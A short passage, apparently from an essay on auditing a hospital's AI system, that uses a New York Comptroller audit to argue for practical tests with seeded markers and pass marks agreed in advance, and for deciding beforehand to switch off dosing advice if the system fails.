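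The best reply also comes from New York, where the Comptroller's review, itself an audit, exposed the weak enforcement because staff tested the hotline with calls and re-examined the published audits. Asking only whether the city had a complaints procedure would have missed the problem, because it had one. The hospital audit likewise tests what happens in practice, since a written policy can't ensure that a physician notices a wrong weight or that "Harrowmere" is removed from a message. Agreeing on the pass marks beforehand also makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

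The time an audit takes is a weaker objection than it may appear. At four minutes each, physicians would need 20 hours in total for the 300 test cases, though the auditor would need much longer to prepare the cases and search the traces. For a system that only books appointments, a checklist and a small marker search would probably be enough.

But a good test doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In 2023 the state Comptroller made recommendations about New York City's own use of AI. McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that three years later the city had only partly carried them out. The hospital should therefore decide before the audit what it will do if the system fails. For instance, if too many wrong doses get through, it could switch off the dosing advice until a second test, with new patients and new markers, gives a better result.
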